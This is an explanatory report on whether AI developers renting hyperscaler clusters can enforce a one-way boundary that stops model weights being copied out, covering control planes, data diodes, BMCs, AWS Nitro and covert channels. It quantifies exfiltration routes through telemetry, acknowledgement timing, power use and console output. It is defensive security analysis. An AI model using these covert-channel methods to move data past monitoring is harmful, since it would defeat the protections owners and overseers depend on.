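# Cloud provider control planes and one-way boundaries for tenants training AI models

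## Cloud control planes and one-way boundaries

A cloud control plane is the set of systems a cloud provider uses to create, change, monitor and bill for the computers it rents out. A one-way boundary is a barrier that lets information cross in only one direction. Developers of the most capable AI models train many of them on clusters that belong to hyperscalers, the companies that run very large public clouds, such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. As a tenant, the developer chooses the software, but the provider owns the machines and keeps a working connection to them. A tenant who fears that someone will copy a model out of the cluster would like a boundary that lets data in but not out. It is not obvious that a tenant can build one on hardware the provider owns.

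### What a thief would take

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that the trained network uses to turn a prompt into a response. Anyone who can read them can copy them. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the US research organisation RAND, focuses on weights because they condense nearly everything expensive about a model, namely the computing, the training data and the improvements in method. It cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. A thief who copies the weights avoids those costs. The thief still needs computers to run the model, which cost little by comparison, and the model's architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal.

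Copying also ends the owner's control over use. Sella Nevo, who directs the RAND centre behind the study, explained why in an interview, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). A company can monitor what customers ask of a model over its API, the interface through which their programs send requests, but it can't monitor use of a private copy. The refusals it trained into the model offer little protection, since further training can remove them. Nobody can recall a copy, either. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked irreversibly.

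Frontier model weights take up terabytes, and RAND considers their size an advantage for the defender because very large transfers are easier to notice or block. By contrast, a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can give away a valuable technique, as *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out. So even a perfect boundary around a cluster protects the weights inside it but does little to stop engineers from revealing what they remember.

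### From a request to a running machine

Cloud engineers took the terms control plane and data plane from network routers. A router's data plane moves packets according to rules, and its control plane creates and distributes those rules. AWS's *Control planes and data planes* applies the same split to cloud computing. The control plane handles requests to create, describe, update, delete or list resources. The data plane is the running server, its disk reads and writes, and the objects it fetches from storage.

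A tenant requests a server with GPUs, the processors that do most AI training, by making an API call to the provider. Before the server starts running at AWS, the control plane finds a physical machine with spare capacity, allocates network interfaces, prepares a storage volume, generates credentials and adds the tenant's firewall rules.

Microsoft's *Azure guidance for secure isolation* describes the route in more detail. Its example is a command to stop a virtual machine (a computer defined in software, which may share a physical server with others), but other management commands follow the same route. The user logs in and receives a token. Azure Resource Manager, the service that receives management commands, checks the token and the user's permissions. It then obtains a second token, which identifies Resource Manager itself, and passes the command to the Compute Resource Provider. That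 service picks the right fabric controller, the software that manages one group of machines. The fabric controller contacts a fabric agent on the physical server, over a connection in which both ends prove their identity with certificates. The agent passes the command to the hypervisor, the layer that divides the server into virtual machines, and the hypervisor carries it out.

The tenant's credentials are used for less than half of a command's path to the server. Below Resource Manager, every token and certificate identifies one of Microsoft's systems, so a command that began inside Microsoft would presumably reach the server by the same path and with the same authority.

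The management path is the connection the control plane uses to reach a server. It runs from the fabric controller to the agent to the hypervisor, separate from the tenant's own network traffic, and carries monitoring data as well as commands. According to Microsoft's description of Azure's infrastructure, each fabric controller provisions and monitors a cluster of about 1,000 machines. Azure's systems also log every management command and send the logs to several analytics services. The measurements and logs that machines send out about their own state are called telemetry.

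The provider's software has extensive power on the server. On Azure, Microsoft's host operating system has direct access to the GPUs, storage controllers and network adapters. Some designs further separate the provider's software from the tenant's. Microsoft moves control-plane services from the main processor to a dedicated controller, Azure Boost, and the AWS Nitro System is broadly similar. The control plane still reaches the server in these designs, but through different hardware.

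The control plane also delivers the tenant's firewall rules. On Azure, the host drops traffic that the tenant's policy does not allow. The tenant writes the policy and the provider's software enforces it, but the policy applies only to the tenant's traffic and does not control the management path.

### Diodes, firewalls and air gaps

A data diode physically limits a connection to one direction. Stevens built one at an Australian defence laboratory from ordinary commercial parts (*An Implementation of an Optical Data Diode*, 1999). Fibre-optic network devices usually exchange data over two fibres, and each device has a light-emitting diode that transmits into one fibre and an optical sensor that receives from the other. Stevens left out one fibre, so light can travel only from the sender's transmitter to the receiver's sensor. Stevens regards the missing fibre as the essential part of the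 device. The sender's transceiver would not work without a carrier signal on its receive port, so Stevens added a third transceiver to supply one.

Commercial products go further. The *Data Diode Security Target*, a certification document for one of them, describes a sender and a receiver on separate circuit boards with separate power supplies. The sending board's optical module contains only a transmitter, and the receiving board's module contains only a sensor.

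The design is attractive because it requires so little trust. Stevens reduces it to two facts: no fibre runs from the receiving side back to the sending side, and nobody has swapped the receiver's sensor for a part that can also transmit. An inspector can check the fibre by eye and the sensor fairly easily. If both are true, secrets on the receiving side stay there even when malicious software is running on both networks.

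Most network protocols don't work over a one-way link because they rely on replies. Stevens used UDP, a protocol that sends packets without waiting for an acknowledgement, and gave each file a serial number so the receiver could detect missing files. The sender can transmit everything twice to guard against loss, but this halves the speed. If files still go missing, someone has to carry a list of them back by hand, because sending it electronically would open a path outward. Throughput can still be high. Stevens cites experiments that reached 98% of the capacity of a 10-megabit link without losing data.

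A firewall can look similar to a diode from the outside, but it applies software rules that allow or deny traffic. *Tactical Data Diodes for Industrial Automation and Control Systems* contrasts this with a diode's single rule, which is enforced by a physically disconnected line. Stevens accepted that a firewall could provide much the same service but with weaker protection, and pointed to the steady stream of bugs in firewall products. An administrator, or an intruder with an administrator's access, can also change a firewall rule remotely, while restoring a diode's missing fibre requires a site visit.

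Buyers should not rely too heavily on the word "diode", though. *One-way transfer device*, an entry in the glossary of the US standards institute NIST, covers mechanisms "usually implemented in hardware" that enforce one-way flow "with varying degrees of assurance". A related product, the unidirectional gateway, combines one-way hardware with software that imitates the servers on the far side, according to NIST's entry *unidirectional gateway*. Programs designed for two-way communication can keep working because they exchange messages with the local imitation.

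An air gap is the absence of any network connection, so people move data by carrying it across on a memory stick, on a laptop or inside a new machine. Waterfall Security's *Cross-Domain Solutions* (2025) warns that the term can now mean a network with an indirect connection to the internet. Even the strict definition had a gap, because a standard version mentioned only physical connections. *Definition of "Air Gapped"* (Josefowitz, 2022) is a reply to a proposal on a security working group's mailing list to add "or wirelessly" to that version.

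A cross-domain solution is a controlled device or service for moving data between networks of different sensitivity. AWS's *What is a Cross-Domain Solution?* divides these into diodes, which pass data one way, and data guards, which allow traffic both ways and inspect all of it against a set of rules. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2019) is stricter and treats a diode as one component among many, alongside content filters, malware scanners and logging. It also says there are effectively unlimited ways to hide data inside other data, so a system that passes complex files can shrink a hidden channel but is unlikely to close it. A guard that lets approved files out of a training cluster would have this weakness, unlike a diode that only lets data in.

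### Which way to point it

A diode that points toward the sensitive network protects secrecy, because files can come in but nothing can carry a secret out. One that points away from the sensitive network protects integrity, because nobody outside can alter the system. Power stations use the outward kind. Owl Cyber Defense's *What is a Data Diode & How Do Data Diodes Work?* describes how turbine readings flow out to the company's network while no command can flow back in. In 2020, reactor-safety advisers to the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, asked for one-way links between the systems that matter most for safety and those that matter less, and specified that software must not be what enforces the one-way flow.

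An AI developer worried about theft wants a diode that only lets data in, which helps secrecy but leaves integrity exposed. Stevens notes that a hostile program could enter through the diode and destroy or corrupt whatever it found, though it could not send anything back out. According to the security manual of the GCSB, New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, a diode forces incoming and outgoing data onto separate paths, which makes it much harder for an attacker to break in and extract data by the same route.

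Cloud telemetry flows out of the servers, so a data diode on the provider's monitoring line would have to point outward. The diode would prevent the provider from tampering with the servers through that line, but the model weights could still leave through it.

### Who opens a connection and which way information flows

Much of the confusion about one-way clouds comes from treating who can start a connection and which way data can move as one question. AWS's *Enable outbound IPv6 traffic using an egress-only internet gateway* explains that this gateway stops machines on the internet from starting a connection with the tenant's servers. The servers can still start connections themselves, and the gateway returns the responses to them, so data moves both ways despite the gateway's name.

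If the gateway is reversed so that connections can only be opened inward, data can still leave the tenant's cluster in replies. For example, when a monitoring system outside the cluster opens a connection and requests a server's temperature, the server sends the reading out without opening a connection itself. Even hardware diodes can support this type of arrangement. Owl Cyber Defense sells a unit with two diodes pointing in opposite directions, in which only the high-security side may start a transfer. Similarly, Microsoft's Azure documentation describes communication from the host operating system to the tenant's virtual machines as "unidirectional", but elsewhere in the same guidance describes those virtual machines passing hardware requests to the host through shared memory.

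One might hope to make replies harmless by stripping them down to a bare "received". Kang and Moskowitz (1993), in *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication*, worked out at the US Naval Research Laboratory why that fails. Call the protected network High and the outside network Low. Low sends messages into a buffer, High removes them, and Low gets an acknowledgement for each message the buffer accepts. Now let an attacker plant software on both sides. The program on High stops removing messages until the buffer is full. From then on Low's next acknowledgement can arrive only when High makes room, so High chooses the moment. If θ is the shortest possible wait, an acknowledgement after θ can stand for 0 and one after 2θ for 1. The number of different sequences N(k) that High can send in time k follows

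N(k) = N(k − θ) + N(k − 2θ)

because every sequence ends in either a short wait or a long one. The capacity of the channel then comes to log₂((1 + √5)/2)/θ, or about 0.69/θ bits per unit of time. If High uses many different delays instead of two, the limit rises to 1/θ.

If θ is one millisecond, the channel can carry at most 1,000 bits per second. At that rate, a terabyte of weights would take about 250 years to move out, but 10,000 servers, each with its own channel of that speed, could move it in a little over nine days. A 256-bit encryption key would take only about a quarter of a second over a single channel, and an attacker who already has an encrypted copy of the weights needs only the key.

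Kang and Moskowitz proposed a device, the Pump, that buffers the messages and adds random delays to the acknowledgements. It narrows the channel with little loss of speed, but they do not claim that it closes the channel. Both were still studying the leak 17 years later, as coauthors of *Directed information and the NRL network pump* (Gorantla, Kadloor and colleagues, 2010). Stevens describes the data diode as the limiting case of such a device, in which the return channel has no capacity. If a design keeps a return channel, its designers have to argue how much that channel carries.

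### The tenant's problem

The tenant wants to hold weights on rented machines so that data, code and commands can enter but no information about the weights can leave by any path, including the management path. The provider owns the servers, network cards, switches and building, so the tenant has little physical control. Microsoft defines tenancy on Azure as "a customer and billing relationship". The provider also needs routine information from its machines, such as whether a server has started, whether a part is failing and how many hours to bill.

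Security engineers would ask how large the trusted computing base is. NIST's *trusted computing base (TCB)* defines this as all the hardware, firmware and software protection mechanisms in a computer system that together enforce a security policy. For a cloud boundary it makes sense to count people too, since a technician with access to the rack can add a cable. Stevens's diode has a trusted computing base of a few parts and a locked room. A firewall rule on a rented server depends on the hypervisor, the host operating system, the fabric agent, the fabric controller, the services above them and the staff who can change any of these.

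Attestation is a partial substitute for owning the machine. The hardware signs a statement of which firmware and software it is running, so a tenant can refuse to load weights onto a server whose software has changed. The signature does not show that the software is free of flaws, and it does not cover switches or cables outside what the hardware measured.

The tenant also needs some data to leave. Engineers have to monitor training runs, and if they work outside the boundary, every chart they view sends data out. A finished model has to reach customers, typically through an online API, and RAND lists this need for constant availability as one reason frontier models are hard to isolate. A strict inward-only boundary is therefore easiest to imagine around a training cluster whose operators work inside it and carry the results out by hand.

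## What a tenant would have to control

In 2017 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, asked industry how to run classified work inside a public cloud. According to Intelligence Community News' *IARPA releases RFI for classified processing in the public cloud*, it wanted to reproduce the properties of an air-gapped private enclave as closely as possible, for limited periods, on a provider's ordinary machines. *Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* (Mosayyebzadeh, Mohan and colleagues, 2019) cites that request and restates it in terms of trust, with the tenant relying on the provider to keep the machines available but alone controlling whether its data stays secret.

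Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer could run someone else's program on private data and be sure that the data would not reach the program's owner. A program that never calls another program cannot leak, but Lampson considered such isolation impractical, since even innocent-looking requests to the operating system can carry a signal. A looser rule lets a confined program call others, provided that each is either confined too or trusted by the customer. The customer cannot confine the operating system and so has to trust it. On a rented cluster, the software in that position belongs to the provider, the party the tenant wants to shut out.

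### What passes between a cluster and its provider

In the table below, "in" means toward the cluster that holds the weights and "out" means away from it.

| Flow | What normally crosses | Inward-only, local or batched version | What the change costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provisioning | Commands and disk images in; status reports out | Set up the whole cluster before loading any weights, then freeze it | Adding or replacing servers on demand |
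| Scheduling | Placement decisions in; load and health out | Reserve whole machines and run the job scheduler inside | The provider's freedom to move work or resell idle machines |
| Firmware and software updates | Files in; version reports out | Bring files in through a diode or on inspected media | Speed of security fixes; the provider's confirmation that they worked |
| Identity checks | Credentials out; approvals in | Run a local identity service, with an inward feed of cancelled accounts | One sign-in system for all the tenant's sites |
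| Name and time services | Queries out; addresses and clock readings in | Keep a fixed address list and a local clock or satellite receiver | Little beyond upkeep |
| Telemetry | Readings out | Analyse readings inside; send short summaries at fixed times, or none | The provider's early warning of failures |
| Billing | Usage records out | Agree a fixed fee in advance | Paying only for what the tenant uses |
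| Support | Logs, memory dumps and screens out; advice and commands in | Bring engineers on site under escort | Speed and access to specialists |
| Removal of failed hardware | Parts out, with whatever they still store | Destroy parts on site | Warranty claims, resale and fault analysis |

Updates suit an inward diode best because they can be installed without a reply, which would only confirm the installation. They are also dangerous, because a malicious update can rewrite the software that enforces every other rule. A tenant can reduce this risk by checking signatures and testing each update on a separate machine first, though this adds some delay.

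A tenant can take over much of the provisioning. Mosayyebzadeh and colleagues built a system called Bolted, in which a newly allocated server starts on an isolated network called the "airlock". The tenant's own attestation service compares measurements of the server's firmware with a list of approved versions. If they match, the server joins the tenant's network and receives the keys for its disks and connections. Allocation and setup took about three minutes, and attestation added about 25% to the setup time. The provider runs only a service of about 3,000 lines of code, which assigns servers to networks by reconfiguring the switches.

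Identity checks can also work without constant contact with the control plane. AWS's *Appendix A*, which gives advice on surviving control-plane failures, explains that existing users can still log in during such a failure, although creating or changing users may not work. AWS therefore recommends creating an emergency administrator in advance and locking the credentials in a vault. The login checks still run on AWS's machines, so a tenant that wanted isolation would have to run the checking service itself.

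A program can send data out through DNS queries, because it chooses the text of each name it looks up. Using a fixed local list of names and addresses instead removes that channel. Clocks are even easier to set safely, because a satellite receiver gets the time without sending anything.

Telemetry is harder to give up. The provider's specialists often work far from the machines and look after many sites, so they want the readings sent to them, though monitoring itself doesn't require this. *Operational Data Analytics in Practice* (2021) describes the German supercomputer SuperMUC-NG, where each computing node sends readings every ten seconds to a nearby management server over a network port reserved for telemetry. The central database discards most of them after 30 days, while a second database keeps the usage accounts for the life of the machine. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial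 Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) describes a similar scheme for planned data centres in orbit, where links to the ground are scarce. Raw readings stay on board for a limited time, and only summaries and excerpts around unusual events go to Earth. A tenant could ask for the same arrangement on the ground, though the summaries would still be an outward channel.

Lampson lists the bill as a leak because the owner of a service has to receive a copy. He estimated that a bill in a restricted format could leak as little as a few bits or tens of bits. If a monthly bill can take any of a million values, it carries about 20 bits, so leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take 13 months of bills. Lampson's remedy was to let the customer determine the bill, much as a company issues a purchase order, and a fixed fee does this for a cluster.

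Support and hardware removal are harder to restrict because nobody knows in advance what will break or what the engineer will need to see. A memory dump taken after a crash may contain the weights themselves. A failed disk is safer if the tenant encrypted it with a key held only in memory. Bolted avoids local disks by default. Its servers start from network storage, and its firmware wipes their memory before another tenant's software can run. But network cards, GPUs and management chips can have their own storage, so a cautious tenant would destroy those parts.

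### Who could enforce a one-way rule

A tenant can configure its own software to send nothing out, but an intruder with administrator rights can reverse that setting, and it doesn't affect the layers beneath that software. The provider's software applies the tenant's firewall rules on the virtual network, so a tenant using those rules would be relying on the provider to enforce a boundary meant to constrain the provider.

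The hypervisor beneath a virtual machine belongs entirely to the provider and can read the machine's memory unless the hardware encrypts it. A tenant can remove this layer by renting bare-metal servers, which are whole physical machines without a provider's hypervisor. Bolted assumes this setup. The server still has a network card, which has its own processor and firmware and handles every packet. Mosayyebzadeh and colleagues could attest a server's main firmware but found no standard way to attest the firmware of network cards or GPUs. They partly addressed this by encrypting data before it reached the network card.

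Each server usually also contains a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer that administrators use to manage the server remotely. *Lights Out* (Moore, 2026) describes it as a separate machine with its own processor, memory, storage and copy of Linux. It starts before the main processor runs any firmware, and only cutting the mains power stops it. On AI servers such as the DGX H100, the BMC gives administrators remote access and a view of the system's health and firmware (NVIDIA, *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure*). The US National Security Agency (NSA, 2023) warned that attackers can use a BMC to alter data on attached disks and to disable the Trusted Platform Module, the security chip that Bolted's attestation depends on.

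The tenant's software has no authority over the BMC. If the BMC has its own network port, someone could unplug the cable, but Moore points out that some servers send the BMC's traffic through the main network card, over the same cable as the tenant's data. The BMC also reports its own firmware version, so malicious firmware can report a false one, and the main processor may be unable to check it. *PMFault* (2023) found that attestation in SGX, Intel's system for protecting programs from the rest of the machine, could not verify the BMC's firmware, which sat on a separate chip. Bolted also has a gap here, because its promise to wipe memory between tenants assumes that the provider cannot rewrite the server's firmware through the BMC.

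Hyperscalers design many of their own servers, so the parts may differ. But some component must be able to start a machine when no tenant software is running on it, and the tenant's software cannot supervise that component.

The switches connect the servers to each other and to the rest of the data centre. Whoever configures them can add a route or copy traffic to another port. Bolted leaves control of the switches with the provider, which its designers consider unavoidable with current networking technology. Whoever controls the building could install a physical data diode on the cables that leave the cluster, but could also lay another cable around it.

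Even if a building has no outgoing data cable, software on the cluster can send data out through the power supply by raising and lowering its electricity use while a meter outside records the changes. Lampson described a similar method on a shared computer, where one program varies its load and another measures the resulting slowdown. With a suitable code, any nonzero effect, however small, can carry a message, though perhaps very slowly. Mosayyebzadeh and colleagues treat power-measurement attacks as beyond the tenant's control and trust the provider with physical security.

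A rule governs only the traffic that passes through the component applying it. Another component can bypass the rule if it can read the protected data and send it out by a different path. In an ordinary cloud, the provider's hypervisor can do both, and a BMC or network card may be able to after a firmware change. A tenant therefore cannot enforce a one-way boundary beneath the lowest layer it controls.

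This argument is about enforcement. It does not imply that any provider copies its tenants' weights, or that a provider could not build a sound boundary for a tenant. It is weakest at its two conditions, because a component may not meet both. A BMC that can read everything but has no path to the outside cannot leak anything, and a switch that handles only encrypted data has little worth leaking.

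### Inspection, encryption and contracts

A cluster of 10,000 servers is much harder for a tenant to inspect than a single diode, because it has far more parts and many of the important ones are chips whose behaviour can't be seen from outside. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting AI models against the most capable states, calls for X-ray examination, material analysis and electrical tests of critical hardware, before first use and periodically after that. A tenant could test a sample of servers this way, but it would learn only the condition of those servers on the day of the test, and a technician could change them afterwards.

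Inspecting the perimeter is more promising. If the tenant checks every cable that leaves the room, shields the room against radio signals, filters the power supply and controls who enters, it matters much less what the BMCs inside are doing. But the tenant then controls the building layer, and the provider's technicians come in only under escort. Inspection works here because the tenant's control now extends down to that layer, as the argument implies. The tenant also loses much of the convenience it rented a cloud for.

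Encryption is meant to meet the other condition. If everything that leaves a server is encrypted with the tenant's keys, the provider's switches and storage handle only unreadable data. In Bolted's tests, encrypting network traffic nearly halved network speed, even with hardware acceleration. Programs that used the network and disks little ran almost as fast as before, while data-heavy ones slowed by about 30%, and the worst cases by around 200%. The tests used older servers on a 10-gigabit network, so they are a poor guide to the slowdown on a modern GPU cluster, where training moves huge amounts of data between machines.

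The larger difficulty is that the processors need readable weights to compute with them. Encrypted memory can hide the weights from the rest of the server if the hardware resists attack. Encrypting network traffic protects it from eavesdroppers, but doesn't stop a compromised program from sending the weights out. Such a program can leak information through the size and timing of encrypted messages, or encrypt the weights with a key the thief already has. Someone inspecting the network could not tell this traffic from the tenant's own.

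The tenant's remaining protection is a contract backed by audits. Lampson observed that a contract is weak against leaks because a leak generally leaves no sign, whereas bad work produces wrong results that the customer can use as evidence in a claim. An auditor can examine staffing, access lists and logs, but many of the logs come from the systems under suspicion. The contract also doesn't bind a thief who has broken into the control plane.

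Contracts are more useful against a lone insider. Mosayyebzadeh and colleagues assume a provider that is honest as an organisation but may employ a dishonest person. Such a provider can divide duties so that no single person can both rewrite the firmware across a data centre and change the published measurements that tenants check it against. A tenant can demand this division in a contract and have an auditor confirm it. That may be a reasonable basis for trust, but the provider still enforces the boundary.

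### How long a terabyte takes to leave

A tenant that cannot close the outward path might still make it narrow. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) gives the reasoning in one example: if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, a thief cannot have taken more than 10 gigabytes, whatever the method of attack. For a model with P parameters stored at b bits each, and a channel that carries R bits per second, the time needed is

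T = P × b / R

One trillion parameters at 8 bits each come to 8 trillion bits, or one terabyte.

| Outward rate | Time for 1 terabyte |
|---|---|
| 1 Gbit/s | 2.2 hours |
| 100 Mbit/s | 22 hours |
| 1 Mbit/s | 93 days |
| 100 kbit/s | 2.5 years |

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) explains why the duration of a leak matters. A very fast leak ends before anyone can react. One that lasts days or weeks gives defenders time to find and stop it, and if it takes months or years, the stolen model may no longer be worth having.

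The table assumes that the thief can use the whole channel day and night, so theft would probably take longer than it shows. Compressing the weights first would shorten the theft, and the table doesn't account for that. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a thief willing to retrain the model afterwards could shrink its weights 16 to 100 times, though most of the models tested were small. A 16-fold reduction would cut a 93-day theft to about six days.

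A limit that looks strict for one server can be loose for a cluster. Suppose each of 10,000 servers returns 10 kbit/s of telemetry, or roughly 300 four-byte readings a second. Together they send 100 Mbit/s, enough to move the terabyte in about 22 hours, with each server leaking only 100 megabytes.

Published telemetry volumes suggest that this amount is realistic. The US supercomputer Summit collected about 460,000 measurements a second from its management controllers and other sensors, according to *Literature Study on Operational Data Analytics Frameworks in Large-scale Computing Infrastructures* (2026). Compression reduced this to 1 megabyte per second for the whole machine, a rate at which sending a terabyte takes just under 12 days. The orbital study estimates 35 to 690 gigabytes of uncompressed health data a day for each megawatt of computing. If a GPU server draws about 10 kilowatts,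 that is 32 to 640 kbit/s per server, well above the 10 kbit/s in the example. The estimate includes sensors that only a spacecraft needs, so a cluster on the ground may produce less.

Raw weights sent in place of the temperature readings would look like nonsense, so a thief would do better to hide the data in traffic that looks normal, a practice called steganography. A program can do this by controlling details that vary in ordinary messages, such as the last digit of a reading, the order of the entries or the exact moment of sending. If looking normal limits the thief to 1% of the 100 Mbit/s, the theft takes 93 days instead of 22 hours.

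Defenders can limit some hidden channels more tightly than others. Rinberg and colleagues studied a model's answers to users, which a trusted computer can check by running the same model with the same random seed and flagging answers that differ too much. For a model with 30 billion parameters, this cut the share of traffic that could carry hidden data to below 0.5%. Telemetry is harder to check because nobody can recompute what a fan speed should have been. A second sensor would expose a reading that was far off, but probably not one with only its last digit changed.

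Lampson's principle of masking, under which the customer decides what goes into every channel that an outsider can observe, suits telemetry better. The tenant could fix the format, length and timing of each report and allow only a few possible values. Suppose every server reports once an hour whether it is healthy, degraded, failed or switched off. Each report carries two bits, so 10,000 servers send 20,000 bits an hour. A thief who controlled every report would need about 45,000 years to send out a terabyte, but could send a 256-bit key in a single hour's reports from 128 servers.

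A diode that only lets data in protects secrets of any size equally well, while a narrow outgoing channel protects large secrets better than small ones. Thiergart and colleagues propose a hardware cap on outgoing traffic and state that it assumes the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary. Keys, passwords and short descriptions of a training method are too small to meet that condition.

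A tenant that relies on a narrow channel would have to keep even encrypted copies of the weights inside the boundary, since a thief who already holds one needs only the key. The cap also has to cover the management path, because a limit on the tenant's own network would not count what a BMC sends through another port. If the provider owns the device that applies the cap, the tenant is again relying on the provider to enforce it.

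## What providers' design documents show

AWS has described the server end of its management path in unusual detail. According to AWS (2024), its Nitro System, a set of custom hardware and software, underlies every type of server that its rental service, EC2, has launched since early 2018. Amazon confirms that this includes all EC2 servers with NVIDIA GPUs or Trainium, the company's own AI chip. Developers who train models on AWS therefore depend on Nitro.

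### Inside a Nitro server

A Nitro server is two or more computers in one case. The tenant's software runs on the main board, which has the processors and memory. One or more Nitro Cards sit beside it, each with its own processor and firmware. According to AWS's *The components of the Nitro System*, everything that passes between the main board and the outside world goes through these cards, including network packets, disk reads and management commands.

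The cards also encrypt stored data and much of the network traffic between servers. The keys are unencrypted only in the cards' protected memory, which neither AWS's operators nor software on the main board can read. This hides the tenant's data from the switches and disks beyond the card. The card still handles readable data unless the tenant encrypts it first, as the Bolted system does.

One of the cards, the Nitro Controller, manages the rest of the server. It stores the firmware for the whole machine on an encrypted drive, and it is the only gateway between the server and AWS's control planes for computing, disks and virtual networks. Commands reach it over a dedicated network. The Controller logs each command and checks who sent it, and each control-plane service may issue only the commands it needs.

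The Nitro Security Chip puts the main board under the Controller's control. It screens every attempt to write to the chips that store firmware, and it sits between the main processor and the BMC, the server's small management computer. The BMC connects to a private network between the cards, and the Controller checks the BMC's firmware before letting it start. This design addresses much of the BMC problem by shifting trust from the BMC to the Controller.

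When the server starts, the Controller first runs code built permanently into its chip, which measures the next piece of firmware before running it. A Trusted Platform Module then releases the keys that decrypt the remaining software only if the measurements have not changed. If they have, the software stays encrypted and AWS takes the server out of service. Once the Controller is running, it verifies the firmware of the main board and the BMC, and the Security Chip releases both from reset. If the server is to run virtual machines, the Controller then presents the hypervisor to the main board as a read-only boot drive.

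This chain makes it hard for an intruder or a previous tenant to leave altered firmware behind. But AWS decides what counts as unaltered, so the chain offers no protection against firmware that AWS has approved.

The Nitro hypervisor has no network software, no general file system and no shell (the program in which an administrator types commands). An attacker who broke into it would find few tools and no direct way to contact the outside.

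### Polling and replies

AWS designed Nitro so that its components never open outbound connections in normal operation. According to AWS's *Passive communications design*, the hypervisor waits for a command from the Controller on a private channel, carries it out and returns the result. The Controller waits in the same way for commands from the EC2 control plane.

Monitoring follows the same rule, even though its purpose is to get data out of the server. The control plane polls the Controller from time to time, and the Controller replies with the latest measurements. The control plane collects the Controller's logs of management commands the same way. Both sides validate the values in each message.

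A Nitro Controller has no legitimate reason to open an outgoing connection, which makes an intrusion easier to spot. Malware usually has to contact its owner, and on most networks it can hide that contact among many legitimate outgoing connections. On a Nitro Controller, a single attempt is a clear sign of a bug or a break-in, and AWS designed EC2 to respond by containing the problem and alerting an operator. An intruder trying to escape from the main board would face this obstacle at the hypervisor and again at the cards.

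Information still leaves in the replies, so an intruder who has taken over the Controller can wait for the next poll and hide data in the answer. Checking the values limits how much data can be hidden but does not prevent it. For example, a field that must hold a percentage is too small for a block of weights but can still carry a few bits.

Software in the tenant's virtual machine can use the channel without breaking into anything. AWS's monitoring service, CloudWatch, collects measurements of processor use. A malicious program can raise and lower its processor use in a pattern, and an accomplice who can read the measurements can decode it. Suppose the control plane takes one reading a minute and the accomplice can tell 100 levels apart. Each reading carries log₂(100), or about 6.6 bits. At that rate, one server would take about 39 minutes to leak a 256-bit encryption key, and 10,000 servers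 would take about 230 years to leak a terabyte of weights.

A compromised Controller would be more dangerous because it writes the whole reply. If it could hide one kilobyte in each reply, the same 10,000 servers could send out the terabyte in 69 days. Passive communication therefore narrows the management path, perhaps by a lot, but does not make it one-way.

Console output can be another way for data to leave. Each virtual machine has a virtual serial port, through which customers can read the text it prints while starting up or log in to repair a faulty network setting. The port is separate from the machine's network connection, so it is useful when the network has failed. For the same reason, a tenant who blocks all outgoing network traffic may still have an outgoing path, open to anyone with the right permissions in the tenant's account. The tenant can withhold those permissions, but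 AWS's systems enforce them.

A bare-metal server has no hypervisor, but the Controller still starts, stops and resets the machine through a private connection to the BMC and through the Security Chip. The cards carry all network and disk traffic, and the Security Chip prevents the tenant's software from rewriting the firmware. Once the main processors have started, the tenant controls every program running on them, including the operating system, but AWS still supplies the firmware and operates the cards.

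### No operator access

AWS states that no system or person can log in to a Nitro server, read the memory of a running virtual machine or read customer data on encrypted disks. Even operators with the highest privileges can do maintenance only through a limited set of commands, none of which gives them customer data. This makes rare faults harder to diagnose, because AWS engineers can't investigate on the affected server and have to work with the customer to reproduce the fault on special test hardware. This is weak evidence for AWS's claim, since a company that had kept a convenient back door would have less reason to accept that difficulty.

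The claim covers customer content on particular machines and disks. It excludes disks that the tenant chose not to encrypt and does not extend to every other AWS service. Across its services, AWS prohibits its staff from accessing customer data remotely but allows exceptions. These limits matter if a developer saves copies of a partly trained model to a separate storage service, although the developer can first encrypt those copies with its own keys.

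The claim also leaves out much of the information that servers and accounts produce. Under AWS's service terms, updated in May 2026, resource names, tags and access rules do not count as customer content, and AWS may use CloudWatch measurements to improve its services. AWS could therefore keep its promise while measurements, logs and console text left the server, so a tenant who wants a one-way boundary needs a stronger promise.

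Someone with physical access to a server can open it without needing a management command. According to AWS's *Nitro System security in context*, guards, video surveillance and two-factor checks control entry to its data centres, and disks that held customer data stay under AWS's control until staff have securely decommissioned them. These precautions protect the tenant against outsiders and careless handling, but AWS's own staff carry them out.

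### An outside review and a contract

AWS hired NCC Group, a British security firm, to examine its claims. Redford and Kuan (2023), in *Bewertung der Sicherheitsaussagen bezüglich der AWS Nitro System APIs*, the German edition of the firm's report, assessed seven of them:

1. AWS employees have no way to log in to a server.
2. Administrative commands cannot reach customer content on it.
3. Employees have no way to read content on the server's own storage or on encrypted network disks.
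4. Employees have no way to read encrypted network data.
5. Every administrative command requires authentication and authorisation.
6. AWS logs every administrative command.
7. Servers run only tested, signed software from an authorised deployment service, and no employee can put code on them directly.

Redford and Kuan concluded that the Nitro design fully supports all seven. They also described safeguards against a dishonest employee acting alone, which suggests that AWS took this threat seriously. An operator's access token works only for specified resources and soon expires, and quotas limit how many servers one operator can affect.

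They interviewed senior Nitro engineers, including the lead developer, and read design documents that AWS supplied, but they did not test the system or examine its implementation in detail. Their scope excluded the hypervisor, the cards and their firmware, the EC2 control plane in general and physical security. They also gave no assurance that AWS had built the system as its documents describe. Liguori's *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities* quotes their main finding, which begins "As a matter of design".

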